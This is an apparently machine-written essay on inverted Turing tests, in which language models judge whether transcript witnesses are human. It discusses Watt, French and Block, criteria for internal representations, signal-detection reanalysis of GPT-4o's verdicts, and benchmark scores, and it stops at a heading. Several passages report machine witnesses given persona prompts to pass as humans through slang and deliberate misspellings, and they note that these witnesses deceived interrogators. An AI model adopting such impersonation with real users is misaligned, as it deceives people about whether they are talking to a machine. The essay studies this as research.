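# Whether language models represent human minds and can tell humans from machines

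## What the question is, and four possible explanations

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. In the last few years, researchers have begun to give language models transcripts of conversations and ask them whether one of the participants was a person or a machine. This is a variant of the Turing test. In the version Alan Turing described in 1950, a human interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden parties, a person and a machine, and tries to work out which is the person. When a machine is the judge, the test is called an inverted Turing test. Stuart Watt proposed it in 1996 as a way to find out whether machines attribute mental states as people do.

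The *transcript* is the written record. In it, an *interrogator* questions a *witness*, the human or machine whose identity is in doubt. The *judge* decides which the witness is, and that decision is the *verdict*. Some language models judge well, while others do no better than chance. The meaning of a good score is less clear, because it could come from extensive knowledge of people or of how they type.

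In an invented transcript, the interrogator asks about the last concert the witness went to. The witness, who writes without capitals or full stops, says it was in june with a couple of friends, but a few messages later complains about queueing outside in gloves, which doesn't fit June. "oh wait that was january," the witness writes, "june was my brothers graduation". Two judges, Ruth and Omar, both answer "human". Ruth relies on the lower-case spelling and the missing apostrophe. Omar relies on the mix-up, because someone who had lived through both days might well remember having cold hands but forget the date, then correct it by remembering what really happened in June. If the witness was a person, both judges are marked correct, although only Omar used an idea of how a person's memory works.

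At least one real judge has reasoned as Ruth does. Rathi, Bergen and Jones (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, quote a participant who was 100 per cent confident that a witness was human because it used texting language like "hbu" and "prob". The witness was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model instructed to write informally and make spelling mistakes. But Omar can go wrong too. According to *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025), language models show much the same pattern of errors as people in classic memory experiments, though they make fewer of them. An operator can also tell a machine to imitate human limits as easily as to use slang. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, reprint a persona prompt (instructions that give a machine witness a character and a way of writing) for a nerdy 19-year-old who never ends a sentence with a full stop, doesn't have wide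 knowledge of the world and doesn't pretend to.

### Asking a language model for a verdict

The judge may itself be a language model. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes how such a model works. Given the words "The cat sat on the", the model assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, which may be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. To do this, it first turns each token in the text into a long list of numbers. At first the list for "sat" carries information about "sat" alone. The model then passes the lists through many layers, and each layer updates a token's list with information from the tokens before it, so the list for "sat" may come to reflect that a cat did the sitting. After the final layer, the model computes its probabilities from the last token's list. To produce a longer text, the program picks a probable token, adds it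 to the end and repeats the process.

The numbers that the model computes for this text are its *activations*, and they last only as long as the computation. The *weights* are lasting numbers that determine how the model computes each layer from the one before. Developers set the weights by training the model to predict how a large amount of existing text continues, adjusting them when the prediction is poor. Afterwards, they usually adjust the weights further towards replies that human or machine raters prefer. If a language model has any grasp of the witness in the January conversation, it would be in the activations.

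Researchers can get a verdict from a model by giving it a transcript and a question and taking its continuation as the answer. Hager and colleagues gave each model two transcripts, A and B, and told it that exactly one witness was human. They instructed it to ignore the interrogator's lines and answer with a single letter and no reasoning. Rathi and colleagues gave GPT-4o one transcript at a time, with the same instructions as their human readers, and collected its confidence and reasons along with its verdict. Different computations can produce the same letter, so a verdict alone doesn't show how the model reached it. The reasons help somewhat, but the same process generates them, and they may not describe what produced the verdict.

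### What would count as a model of human minds

"It has a model of human minds" can mean almost anything unless it comes with tests. Carrying information is too weak a test. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, as *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out, and a system can likewise carry a great deal of information about something without having any state that represents it. After a language model has processed the January transcript, one could probably recover the number of commas from its activations, but that would not show that the commas affected the verdict.

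Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned three conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept into experiments on language-processing networks. In one example, a network wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A possible explanation is that the network mistook "waltzes" for a verb. What would have to be true inside the network for that explanation to be right?

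*Information.* The activations have to carry information about the property, here the part of speech. The amount of information is I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property Z and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains when the activations h are known. Harding tests for this information with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the property from the activations alone. The probe's average error on sentences it was not trained on gives an upper bound on the remaining uncertainty, and therefore a lower bound on the information.

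The network has to *use* that information for its task. To test this, the experimenter reduces the information about one property, changes the rest of the activations as little as possible, and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a network gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent after "the man with the children". Without its information about singular and plural, it should give each about 50 per cent. If it instead gave "was" 99 per cent and "were" 1 per cent, the output would have changed, but this would not be evidence that the network had been using that information.

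*Misrepresentation.* The activations must be able to represent the property incorrectly, which differs from carrying no information about it. One can test the suggestion about "waltzes" by correcting the activations to mark a noun and checking whether the network then rates the sentence as more likely to be grammatical. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) restates the same three conditions and gives the example of a network that treats two different inputs as the same and then outputs the wrong label.

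Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects that these conditions tie a representation to a single task. A map of Toronto should explain how its owner gets between any two points in the city, and a "map" that worked for only one journey would be more like a memorised list of turnings. The objection seems right, and it matters here because a structure useful only for sorting transcripts is hardly a model of minds. Yetman would also drop the misrepresentation condition, because a driver who keeps to the highways does well with a map that has every other street wrong. That may be a good reason to leave the condition out of a general theory of representation, but the condition is worth keeping as a test of a judge, since someone who misreads a person makes different mistakes from someone who miscounts apostrophes.

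So let us say that a language model has a *usable model of human minds* if some structure in its activations meets four conditions:

1. It carries information about what people know, want, feel or can do.
2. The language model uses that information, so that taking it away makes the output worse in a predictable way.
3. It can be wrong about a particular person, and when it is, the output goes wrong to match.
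4. It serves several tasks, such as judging who is human, predicting what somebody will do next, and working out what a person who missed the news still believes.

In the January case, the relevant information might be that the witness had confused two occasions. Removing it should make a judge like Omar unsure, and should also make the judge less accurate in guessing what the witness would say if the interrogator asked about the graduation.

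These conditions can be met to different degrees. Harding does not present hers as strictly necessary and sufficient, and she regards the experiments as an ideal that real ones approximate. The hardest condition to meet is "leave the rest alone", because one set of activations carries information about many properties. If casual spelling and being human nearly always occur together in the data, an intervention on one is likely to disturb the other. Where nobody can separate two properties, there may be no fact of the matter about which of them the network represents. One remedy she mentions is to test on inputs that have one property without the other, such as the formal person and the casual machine below.

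None of this requires the language model to be conscious or to understand people in some richer sense. Harding is concerned only with representations in the parts of a system, and Yetman's standard cases, such as the cognitive map and the feature detector, work without awareness. Yetman leaves open whether the model understands people. Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that language models have internal representations, but they find the evidence on beliefs and desires inconclusive. Researchers can establish that a structure carries information about a witness's memory, and that the verdict depends on it, without settling whether the model is conscious or understands people.

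Yetman uses Othello-GPT to argue against the view that a language model has no representations and is just an enormous look-up table, which matches stored inputs to stored outputs. Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They withheld a quarter of the game tree in training, and the model still made legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time when they tested it on the full range of games. Goldstein and Levinstein report that probes could classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. An Othello board is very different from somebody's memory of a concert, but we can't rule out in advance that a language model has a model of human minds just because it predicts the next word.

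### Four explanations

Suppose, then, that a language model gives the right verdict on most transcripts. Why?

On the **style explanation**, the model, like Ruth, sorts text by surface cues such as length, spelling, slang, punctuation and how probable the wording is. It doesn't need to represent who wrote the text or why.

The **familiarity explanation** is that the judge recognises text like its own, or like machine text in its training data. Hager and colleagues raise this worry about their own results. Their best model judges were released after the witness models, so the judges' training data may have included text written by those witnesses.

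According to the **label-association explanation**, the model has learned only which words usually go with "human" and which with "AI". Many texts describe humans as forgetful and machines as tireless, for example. A model could pick up the phrase "humans make mistakes" and answer "human" for the January transcript, sounding exactly like Omar, without understanding why a person would naturally make that particular mistake.

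According to the **mind-model explanation**, the judge has a usable model of human minds, in the sense just given, and its verdict depends on that model. Rathi and colleagues say that a judge with a better latent model of human and machine minds should be more accurate. But high accuracy doesn't by itself show that a judge has such a model, because the three other explanations can account for the same score.

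The explanations lead to different predictions in unusual cases. In the table, (a) to (c) concern verdicts. In (d), the text stays the same and only the description of the conversation partner changes, from "human" to "AI" or vice versa.

| Case | Style | Familiarity | Label association | Mind model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) A machine writes casually | "Human" | "Machine", as long as the wording still resembles models the judge knows | "Human", if the casual words are ones that usually go with people | Spelling matters little; the verdict turns on whether the witness knows, forgets and wants things as a person would |
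| (b) A person writes formally | "Machine" | "Human", unless the prose happens to resemble a model's | "Machine", if the words are ones that usually go with AI | "Human", if the replies fit a person in that situation |
| (c) The machine is of an unknown type | Depends on how polished the text is | Close to guessing, or "human" | Depends on whether the text contains stock words about AI | "Machine", where the replies fit no plausible person |
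| (d) Only the partner's label changes | No change | No change | A change along the lines of what people usually write about humans and AIs | A change only where the label bears on what the partner can know, feel or do |

Some of these cells are less decisive than they look. A wrong verdict in (a) does not refute the mind-model explanation, because a good enough persona prompt may produce replies that really fit a person. Case (c) depends on which judge the machine is unfamiliar to. Eliza, a chatbot from the 1960s, matches keywords and substitutes them into ready-made replies. GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on how probable a text is for a language model, was right on 89 per cent of all the pairs that Hager and colleagues gave it but on only 59 per cent of those with Eliza, as the familiarity explanation predicts. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, identified Eliza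 as the machine every time, but they may not have done so by noticing the absence of a mind. Eliza's style is odd enough to identify it, and Eliza is so famous that its conversations are very probably in the models' training text.

As for (d), label effects do occur. In *Comparing LLM and Human Responses to Human- and AI-labeled Partners*, GPT-3.5-turbo asked more questions and used more words about mental states when its partner was labeled "human", although every partner was the same model. The style and familiarity explanations cannot account for that difference. The other two can, and choosing between them requires knowing whether the model adjusts to what a given partner could know or only reacts to the label.

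More than one of the four explanations can apply to the same judge. A judge might go by spelling when it is striking and think about memory only when it isn't. The same cue can also fit two explanations, since knowing that students drop their capitals because they type fast on phones is knowledge about people as well as about text. We should therefore ask how much each explanation contributes to a given judge's verdicts. If we retype the January transcript with capitals and full stops, Ruth should change her verdict, but Omar shouldn't. If we then restore the lower case and have the witness get both dates right the first time, only Omar loses the reason for his verdict. A language model that changed its verdict both times would be relying partly on Ruth's kind of reason and partly on Omar's, though the second change might still come from a phrase about humans making mistakes.

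## The inverted Turing test and the objection that a mindless judge could pass

Stuart Watt, the cognitive scientist who proposed the inverted Turing test, wanted to know how people come to see minds in things. He made his case in *Naive psychology and the inverted Turing test*, a 1996 article in the electronic journal *Psycoloquy*, and at greater length in his doctoral thesis, *Seeing things as people* (1998).

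Philosophers have long asked how anyone can know that somebody else has a mind. Hardly anyone worries about this in daily life, because people naturally treat others as having beliefs, feelings and aims, and predict what they will do. Watt calls this habit of mind *naive psychology* in the article and common-sense psychology in the thesis. It can be wrong. Part of it, on his account, is a quick check of how similar something is to oneself. He cites research by Eddy and colleagues, who found that people credit animals with mental states roughly according to the animals' place on the old, false "evolutionary ladder".

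An interrogator in the ordinary Turing test uses the same faculty. Turing put the witness at the far end of a teleprinter link so that its appearance wouldn't count. Watt answers that the teleprinter is itself a cue, because people associate it with dumb machines. The verdict therefore depends on the interrogator as well as the witness, and the interrogator can mistake a machine for a person or a person for a machine.

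Watt thinks that in practice the witness needs naive psychology too, since even a chat about "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" takes some idea of people's feelings. But he grants that a machine might conceivably find the right words in another way. If much of the test's power lies with the observer, anyone who wants to study naive psychology in a machine should make the machine the observer. The sociologist Harry Collins had pointed out that people repair the defects in a machine's side of a conversation, while machines can't repair the defects in ours. Watt sees it as a further advantage that a machine acting as judge has to make such repairs itself.

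### The pass condition

Watt's condition requires the machine's ability to discriminate to equal a person's. The machine must be able to tell a human from any machine that a human observer would catch in a normal Turing test. It must also be unable to tell two humans apart, or to tell a human from a machine of the same class as itself.

To pass, a machine must therefore judge as people do, including making similar mistakes. Suppose people pick out the human 95 per cent of the time when the other witness is an old chatbot, and 50 per cent of the time when it is a superb imitation. A machine that scores 95 and 50 per cent can pass, while one that scores 100 and 90 per cent fails, although it makes far fewer mistakes. A detector that beats human judges would fail for the same reason, and one detector's better performance than language models does not count as a pass either. Equal average accuracy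 is not quite enough, because two judges can each be right about 70 transcripts in 100 and still disagree about 60 of them if they never misjudge the same one. A pass in Watt's sense requires agreement case by case, which experimenters have since begun to measure.

A machine that copies people's verdicts also copies their gullibility. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block had already objected that the ordinary test depends on how gullible the judge is. He recalls that Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk privately to Eliza, the program he had written. Whether Eliza thinks should not depend on her judgment. This dependence is a serious fault in a definition of intelligence, but it matters much less for Watt, who is studying the tendency to see minds and wants the machine to have it too, errors included.

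The phrase "of the same class as itself" causes more trouble because it can make the condition contradictory. If Eliza is the judge, the first half of the condition forbids it to tell Eliza from a human, but the second half requires it to, because people can do so easily. Under a literal reading, only a machine whose own kind already fools people can pass. Watt also used another wording, in which the judge must fail to tell a human from a machine that can pass the normal test. That version avoids the contradiction and seems better.

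Watt also worried that a machine judging its own kind could use private knowledge of how it is built, much as a man trying to pick out a twin he has never met could ask each candidate's eye colour. His remedy was to choose the participants so that this can't happen. An experimenter who uses a language model to judge text from a closely related model breaks this rule, and can't rule out that the judge succeeds because the text is familiar.

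The condition also makes some failures hard to interpret. A machine that understood people better than people do might detect impostors who fool everyone else. It would then fail Watt's test, but this wouldn't show that it lacked a model of human minds.

### A judge with a stored list

Robert French, another cognitive scientist, replied in *Psycoloquy* that a simple program with no understanding could pass the inverted test. He based this reply on his earlier work on the ordinary test. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, French (1990) accepted Turing's claim that a machine that passed would be intelligent, but doubted his other claim, that someone would build one in the foreseeable future. *Peeking behind the screen* (French, 2000) explains why he doubted it.

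A machine can look up which city the Eiffel Tower is in, but French proposes questions that people answer from a largely unconscious network of associations, built up by living with human bodies in a human culture. He calls these questions *subcognitive*. For example, he asks readers to rate "Flugly" from 1 to 10 as a name for a glamorous Hollywood actress and for a child's teddy bear. He says most people would find it awful for the actress and perfectly suitable for the bear, since it faintly suggests "fluffy" and "cuddly", though nobody learned this as a rule. He also has readers rate banana splits as medicine and say whether freshly baked bread smells nicer than a newly mown lawn. Another question involves a small experiment in which people press their palms together, fold down both middle fingers so that the knuckles touch, and try to part the other pairs of fingertips one at a time.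 Anyone with hands can discover in seconds that the ring fingers won't separate.

French's interrogator first puts a long list of these questions to a random sample of the human witness's population. The distribution of their answers is the *human profile*. During the test, she asks both witnesses the same questions and identifies as human the one whose answers are statistically closer to the profile. French thought that a machine that hadn't lived a human life might guess a few answers but could never match the whole profile.

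After the survey, however, the interrogator's work is clerical. A program could store the questions together with the average human answers. For each witness it could then compute a distance such as

d = |a₁ − m₁| + |a₂ − m₂| + … + |aₙ − mₙ|,

where a₁ is the witness's answer to the first question, m₁ is the average human answer to it, and so on down the list. The program names the witness with the larger distance as the machine. Two humans will come out about equally close, so it can't tell them apart. A machine that answers as people do will also come out close. One that answers oddly will come out far away, and the program will catch it. That appears to be everything Watt required, from a program with no idea what a teddy bear is.

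French's program works because marking answers is easier than producing them. Someone who knows no chemistry will fail a chemistry exam but can mark one with an answer key. Watt had already considered the objection that a program might simulate a judge. He replied that simulating a human's ability to tell people from machines is far from trivial, because it seems to require all the background knowledge needed to pass the ordinary test. French's program does depend on such knowledge, but the people in the survey supplied it.

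The program meets the first two conditions in the earlier definition of a usable model of human minds. Its stored averages carry information about what people feel, and without them its verdicts would be guesses. But it holds nothing about a particular witness except a distance from the average, so it can't misread that person the way Omar might. It also does only one job, and couldn't predict the witness's answer to a question outside its list.

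The program also has to ask its own questions. A language model reading someone else's conversation can't do that, and few interrogators bring up Flugly. The program may not judge as people do, either. French concedes that people from other cultures and people with disabilities would stray from the profile. The program would call them machines, while an ordinary interrogator might guess why their answers were unusual. It would also catch a machine that chats well enough to fool most people but has strange opinions about smells, which is also a mistake by Watt's condition. So the program matches French's ideal interrogator, who uses the same list, better than it matches people in general. A programmer could presumably correct this with records of how ordinary interrogators judge, and the program would still be mindless.

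### Whether word statistics could supply the answers

French assumed that humanlike answers have to come from living a human life. In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, Turney (2001) argued that they can come from text. He agreed with French that the Turing test is too strong a test of intelligence in general. His only disagreement was that he thought a machine without a body could answer the questions, and he offered a program called PMI-IR as evidence.

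PMI-IR counts web pages to measure how strongly two words are associated. To rate Flugly as an actress's name, Turney had a search engine count the pages that contain both "actress" and "glamorous". He then counted how many of those had "actress" within ten words of a capitalised word beginning "Flu". Dividing the second count by the first estimates the probability of a Flu- word, given "actress" in that setting. He did the same for the other roles, using "movie" and "teddy" as the context words, and stretched the results evenly over the scale from 1 to 10. To avoid adjusting the method until he liked the answers, he fixed each calculation in advance and allowed himself one try.

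| "Flugly" as a name for | Pages with a Flu- word nearby | Share | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| a glamorous actress | 1 of 12,216 | 0.000082 | 1 |
| an accountant in a W. C. Fields film | 4 of 21,682 | 0.00018 | 2 |
| a child's teddy bear | 421 of 508,833 | 0.00083 | 10 |

The ratings fall in the order French had expected, although he thought the name was a good one for the accountant. There is very little evidence behind them. The only page found for the actress was about an advertising campaign by milk processors, and the word beginning with "Flu" was "Fluid". When Turney turned to smells, the program gave a hospital corridor 5 out of 10 only because it found no page with the corridor near "nice" or "bad", and 5 was the default. Turney admits that he compared the ratings only with an informal survey, and he claimed only to have shown that human-like answers were possible.

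French and Labiouse (2001), in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, tested PMI-IR on new questions, and it did badly. Twenty-six American undergraduates judged lawyers to be most like slimeballs, bastards, dogs and sharks. PMI-IR rated slimeballs lowest, at 1.06, just below kangaroos at 1.17. It also rated John the best of twenty names for both a father and a mother, and its two sets of ratings correlated at 0.99. The ratings were so similar because "mother" usually appears near "father", and a program that only counts neighbouring words cannot learn that mothers are women.

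They added that the machine would fail even with a much better program, because the interrogator could run her list of questions through the program beforehand and keep only those it got wrong. An experimenter who suspects that a judge relies on a shortcut can filter transcripts in the same way, keeping only those on which the shortcut gives the wrong verdict.

French and Labiouse seem to have won the argument about PMI-IR, but its failures don't establish their stronger claim that a machine can't get the answers from text. PMI-IR counts which words appear near each other, whereas a language model computes each word's role in its sentence, so it need not confuse mothers with fathers just because the words appear together. It still learns from writing, which, as Turney observed, contains much subcognitive knowledge. If a language model rates Flugly as people do, that therefore doesn't show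 that it has lived like a person. A language model acting as the judge might not need French's survey either, since it could estimate how people would answer and compare the witness's answers with that estimate. Such a judge would have some information about people's reactions, but it could have learned this as a set of verbal associations, so the label-association explanation would still be possible.

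### The charge of redundancy

Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and logician, objected in the same journal that the inverted test is redundant. An interrogator in the ordinary test may type anything, so she could paste in two conversations and ask the witness which of them involved a machine. A witness that judged differently from a person would reveal that it was a machine. Any machine that passes an unrestricted ordinary test must therefore already judge as people do.

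Watt had already encountered this criticism in Daniel Dennett's view that the Turing test needs no robotic extension because a probing conversation already detects robotic capacities. He conceded that such a conversation would probably detect naive psychology too, if the interrogator were critical and had no time limit. But he argued that no such interrogator exists because people see minds too readily, so a separate test is useful in practice.

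That defence seems good enough here. An eyesight check still measures eyesight, even if a driving test includes everything in it. A researcher who wants to know how a language model judges people can collect its verdicts on a few hundred transcripts without staging an unlimited interrogation. Bringsjord may be right that whatever can pass as a person can also judge as a person does. But French's program shows that the converse is false, because it can mark other people's answers but couldn't hold a conversation for a minute.

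### What the table machine proves

Block defends a more general doctrine, which he calls *psychologism*, that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. Two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation, yet only one of them might be intelligent. His example is a machine with a look-up table that lists a sensible next remark for every conversation that could have taken place so far. Watt reports estimates of 10⁵⁰ to 10¹²⁰ entries for the table, while only about 10¹⁸ seconds have passed since the universe began. Nobody could build the machine, but Watt accepts that the argument is logically correct.

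A judge could work the same way, by looking up its verdicts in a table that lists every possible transcript with the verdict a typical person would give. It would satisfy Watt's condition perfectly without containing a model of anybody's mind. Philosophers say in such cases that behaviour *underdetermines* its cause, meaning that more than one cause would produce exactly the same behaviour. So even a perfect pass can't prove that the judge has a model of human minds.

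McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, argues that the example is fair only under two conditions. The table must really be exhaustive, with no reliance on a vaguely imagined set of tricks, and it must not have been made by sentient beings who acted out all the possible responses. The second condition matters a great deal for a table of verdicts because, if people had filled it in, each verdict would depend on their understanding of other people, just as French's program depends on the survey.

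The argument shows less about real judges than it may seem to. If a transcript has 100 words drawn from a vocabulary of only 1,000, there are 10³⁰⁰ possible transcripts, while the observable universe has around 10⁸⁰ atoms. So a language model that judges new transcripts well can't be looking them up in a table. It must have something that carries over from the text it has seen to new text.

But that something could be Ruth's rule, "Lower case means human", which fits on one line and gives a verdict on all 10³⁰⁰ transcripts. The argument from size therefore protects the ordinary test much better than the inverted one. A witness has to write pages of suitable replies, and it is hard to see how a one-line rule could do that, but a judge gives one of two answers and will be right half the time by luck.

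These objections don't make a pass worthless. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, tries to reconcile philosophers' conventional view that passing is not sufficient for intelligence with the strong feeling that a machine's passing would count for something. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, describes a continuing dispute in which some people think language models have passed and are therefore intelligent, others think they have passed without being intelligent, and others deny that they have passed. Treating a pass as evidence, to be weighed like any other, removes part of the difficulty. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test* calls this the inductive view and traces it to James Moor in 1976.

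How strong the evidence is depends on how likely a judge without a model of minds would be to pass as well. In the notation of probability,

odds after the pass = odds before × P(pass | mind model) / P(pass | shortcut).

Suppose we start out thinking that a judge is four times as likely to use a shortcut as a model of minds. If a judge with a model of minds would pass 80 per cent of the time, and a judge with a shortcut 20 per cent, then a pass multiplies the odds of a model by four and makes the two explanations equally likely. Now suppose that in every transcript the human types casually and the machine writes polished prose. A judge using Ruth's rule would then also pass 80 per cent of the time, so a pass would leave the odds at four to one against a model of minds.

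## Experiments in which language models judge who is human

Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, have twice asked language models to judge transcripts of live Turing tests. In the first study, *GPT-4 Is Judged More Human than Humans in Displaced and Inverted Turing Tests*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and people as judges. The people were *displaced judges*, who read the conversations but took no part in them. They were right 48.6 per cent of the time, compared with 64.8 per cent for the live interrogators. The language models also did worse than the interrogators, and overall the judges who only read the transcripts scored below chance. But the interrogators and the readers came from different populations, and the readers may have done worse for that reason rather than because they couldn't ask their own questions.

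### The 2025 replication

The team later repeated the experiment with interrogators and readers from a single population (Rathi and colleagues, 2025). This time, 111 undergraduates played 616 games of up to five minutes, 221 with a human witness and 395 with a machine. Most of the machine witnesses were GPT-4o with one of nine prompts, and the rest were Eliza. Fifty people then read 50 transcripts each, and GPT-4o judged the same transcripts.

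The live interrogators were right 64 per cent of the time and the displaced people 60 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4o was right 49 per cent of the time. It identified Eliza as a machine in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 88 per cent for the displaced people. Both were often fooled by the casual GPT-4o witness, which wrote "hbu" and "prob". The displaced people called this witness human 84 per cent of the time, more often than they called real people human, and GPT-4o as judge did so 95 per cent of the time.

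The usual measure of the case-by-case agreement that Watt's condition requires is *kappa*,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of transcripts on which two judges agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by luck, given how often each of them answers "human". Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than luck. GPT-4o reached 0.20 with the live interrogators and 0.27 with the consensus of the displaced people. The two groups of people reached 0.43 with each other, and the displaced people 0.54 among themselves. Since even people agree only moderately, Rathi and colleagues doubt that matching any particular person's verdicts is a meaningful standard for a machine.

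The judges also explained their verdicts, and the researchers had GPT-4o sort the explanations into types. When people answered "machine", they mostly mentioned unnatural replies, a lack of personality or trying too hard, and sometimes a strange tone or faultless grammar. When they answered "human", they said the witness came across as a plausible person, wrote informally or had a convincing backstory. GPT-4o gave broadly similar reasons, but it was much more likely than people to cite politeness and perfect grammar as signs of a machine, and an informal tone or humour as signs of a person. If we take these explanations at face value, GPT-4o relied on Ruth's kind of evidence more than people did, though people used plenty of it too.

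Rathi and colleagues conclude from GPT-4o's low score that it is less sensitive than people to the differences between human and machine behavior, to the extent that judging well requires a latent model of how each behaves.

### Sensitivity and response bias

Another possible reason for the low score is that GPT-4o was too ready to call witnesses human. It called 81 per cent of them human, though 64 per cent were machines. It was right about 92 per cent of the humans but only 25 per cent of the machines. A judge who always answered "machine" would have scored 64 per cent, as high as the live interrogators.

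Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates the ability to tell two things apart from the habit of favouring one answer. The theory assumes that each transcript gives the judge an impression of how human the witness is, and that the judge answers "human" when this impression is above a cut-off. Human witnesses seem more human on average, but some machines seem more human than some humans. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. *Response bias*, written c, is the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between them. A negative c means that the cut-off is below the midpoint, so the judge readily answers "human".

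Let H be the share of human witnesses that a judge calls human, and F the share of machine witnesses that it calls human. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Rathi and colleagues did not make this calculation, but they reported the rates it needs. For GPT-4o, d′ = z(0.92) − z(0.75) = 1.405 − 0.674 = 0.73. For the displaced people, d′ = z(0.73) − z(0.47) = 0.613 + 0.075 = 0.69.

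| Judge | Humans called human | Machines called human | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 75% | 49% | 0.73 | −1.04 |
| Displaced people | 73% | 47% | 60% | 0.69 | −0.27 |
| Live interrogators | 71% | 40% | 64% | 0.81 | −0.15 |

GPT-4o and the displaced people are therefore about equally sensitive, but GPT-4o is much more biased towards answering "human". If GPT-4o kept its sensitivity but had the displaced people's bias, it would be right about 74 per cent of the humans and 54 per cent of the machines, or 61 per cent of this sample. This would put it one point above the displaced people instead of eleven points below them.

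GPT-4o's tendency to answer "human" also limits its kappa. It gave that answer 81 per cent of the time and the interrogators only 51 per cent, so they could have agreed in at most about 70 per cent of cases. Even that much agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.39, below the 0.43 between the two groups of people.

The calculation pools all the machine witnesses, although Eliza and the casual GPT-4o are very different. Taking each of these alone gives similar results. Against Eliza, d′ is 2.40 for GPT-4o and 1.79 for the displaced people. Against the casual witness, it is −0.24 and −0.38, so both judged that machine human slightly more often than the actual humans. The calculation also assumes that impressions of humans and of machines are equally spread out. If they aren't, d′ depends partly on the judge's cut-off, which makes it less reliable for comparing judges with such different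 cut-offs. Researchers could test this assumption with the judges' confidence ratings, which show what would happen at other cut-offs.

Pooling fifty people's judgments may also make them look less sensitive than a typical one of them is, because their cut-offs differ. With 616 transcripts, chance alone could shift GPT-4o's d′ by nearly 0.3 in either direction. So the results don't show that GPT-4o tells humans from machines as well as people do, only that the gap in accuracy is poor evidence that it does worse.

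For Watt, though, GPT-4o's lean toward answering "human" would itself be a finding, because he wanted to know how readily an observer sees minds in things. GPT-4o judged three out of four machines to be human. But it could have done so without any idea of what humans are like, by applying a rule as simple as Ruth's to a sample full of machines that had been told to type badly.

### Choosing between two witnesses

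Forced choice removes this bias. The judge sees two transcripts, knows that exactly one witness is human, and has to say which. Suppose a judge rates the human 8 out of 10 for humanness and the machine 7, and calls anything above 5 human. It would wrongly call the machine human if it judged each transcript separately, but it would choose correctly between the two. Adding the same amount to both ratings doesn't change which is higher, so it doesn't change the choice.

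Under the assumptions above, a judge with sensitivity d′ would choose correctly with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ, the inverse of z, converts a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. For the 2025 transcripts, the predicted accuracy is about 70 per cent for GPT-4o and 69 per cent for the displaced people, instead of 49 and 60 per cent.

Inverse Turing Bench is a public forced-choice benchmark on which Hager and colleagues reported results in 2026. Its transcripts come from a three-party Turing test, in which an interrogator talks to a human and a machine side by side for five minutes and then decides which is the human. Jones and Bergen first reported this experiment in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published it in 2026. The machines were Eliza, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B. Interrogators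 judged GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt to be the human 73 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for LLaMA with the same prompt, 23 per cent for Eliza and 21 per cent for GPT-4o, which had no persona.

The interrogators' explanations suggest that some of them found it hard to tell the human from the machine. One was 87 per cent confident that Witness A, which was GPT-4.5 with its persona, was the human, and wrote, "A had human vibes. B had human imitation vibes." Another wrote, "I hope a real human wouldn't be this hostile," and mistook Eliza for the human, apparently because the real person had been rude.

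Hager and colleagues kept only the longer dialogues, which left 557 pairs. The table gives the scores of some of their judges. Some language models write out reasoning before they answer, and the table shows each model at its best reasoning setting.

| Judge | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 60.1% |
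| Kimi K2.6 | 57.5% |
| Live human interrogators | 54.6% |
| GPT-4 | 48.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 (35b) | 45.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.9% |

Larger and newer models generally did better. GPT-3.5 got 39.9 per cent of the pairs right, which is too far below the score expected from guessing, about half, to be chance. It must have detected some real difference between humans and machines but applied the labels the wrong way round. That seems a likely mistake for a model that associates machines with Eliza's style and people with good sentences, but the score alone can't confirm it.

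More reasoning made little consistent difference. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77.6 per cent with no reasoning and 77.9 per cent with the maximum. GPT-5.4 gained about four points at its higher setting, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost nearly five at its highest. Opus seems to have most of what it relies on before it writes out any reasoning. This is consistent with the mind-model explanation, because Omar might also feel that the mix-up about the concert is human before working out why.

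### Scoring higher than people

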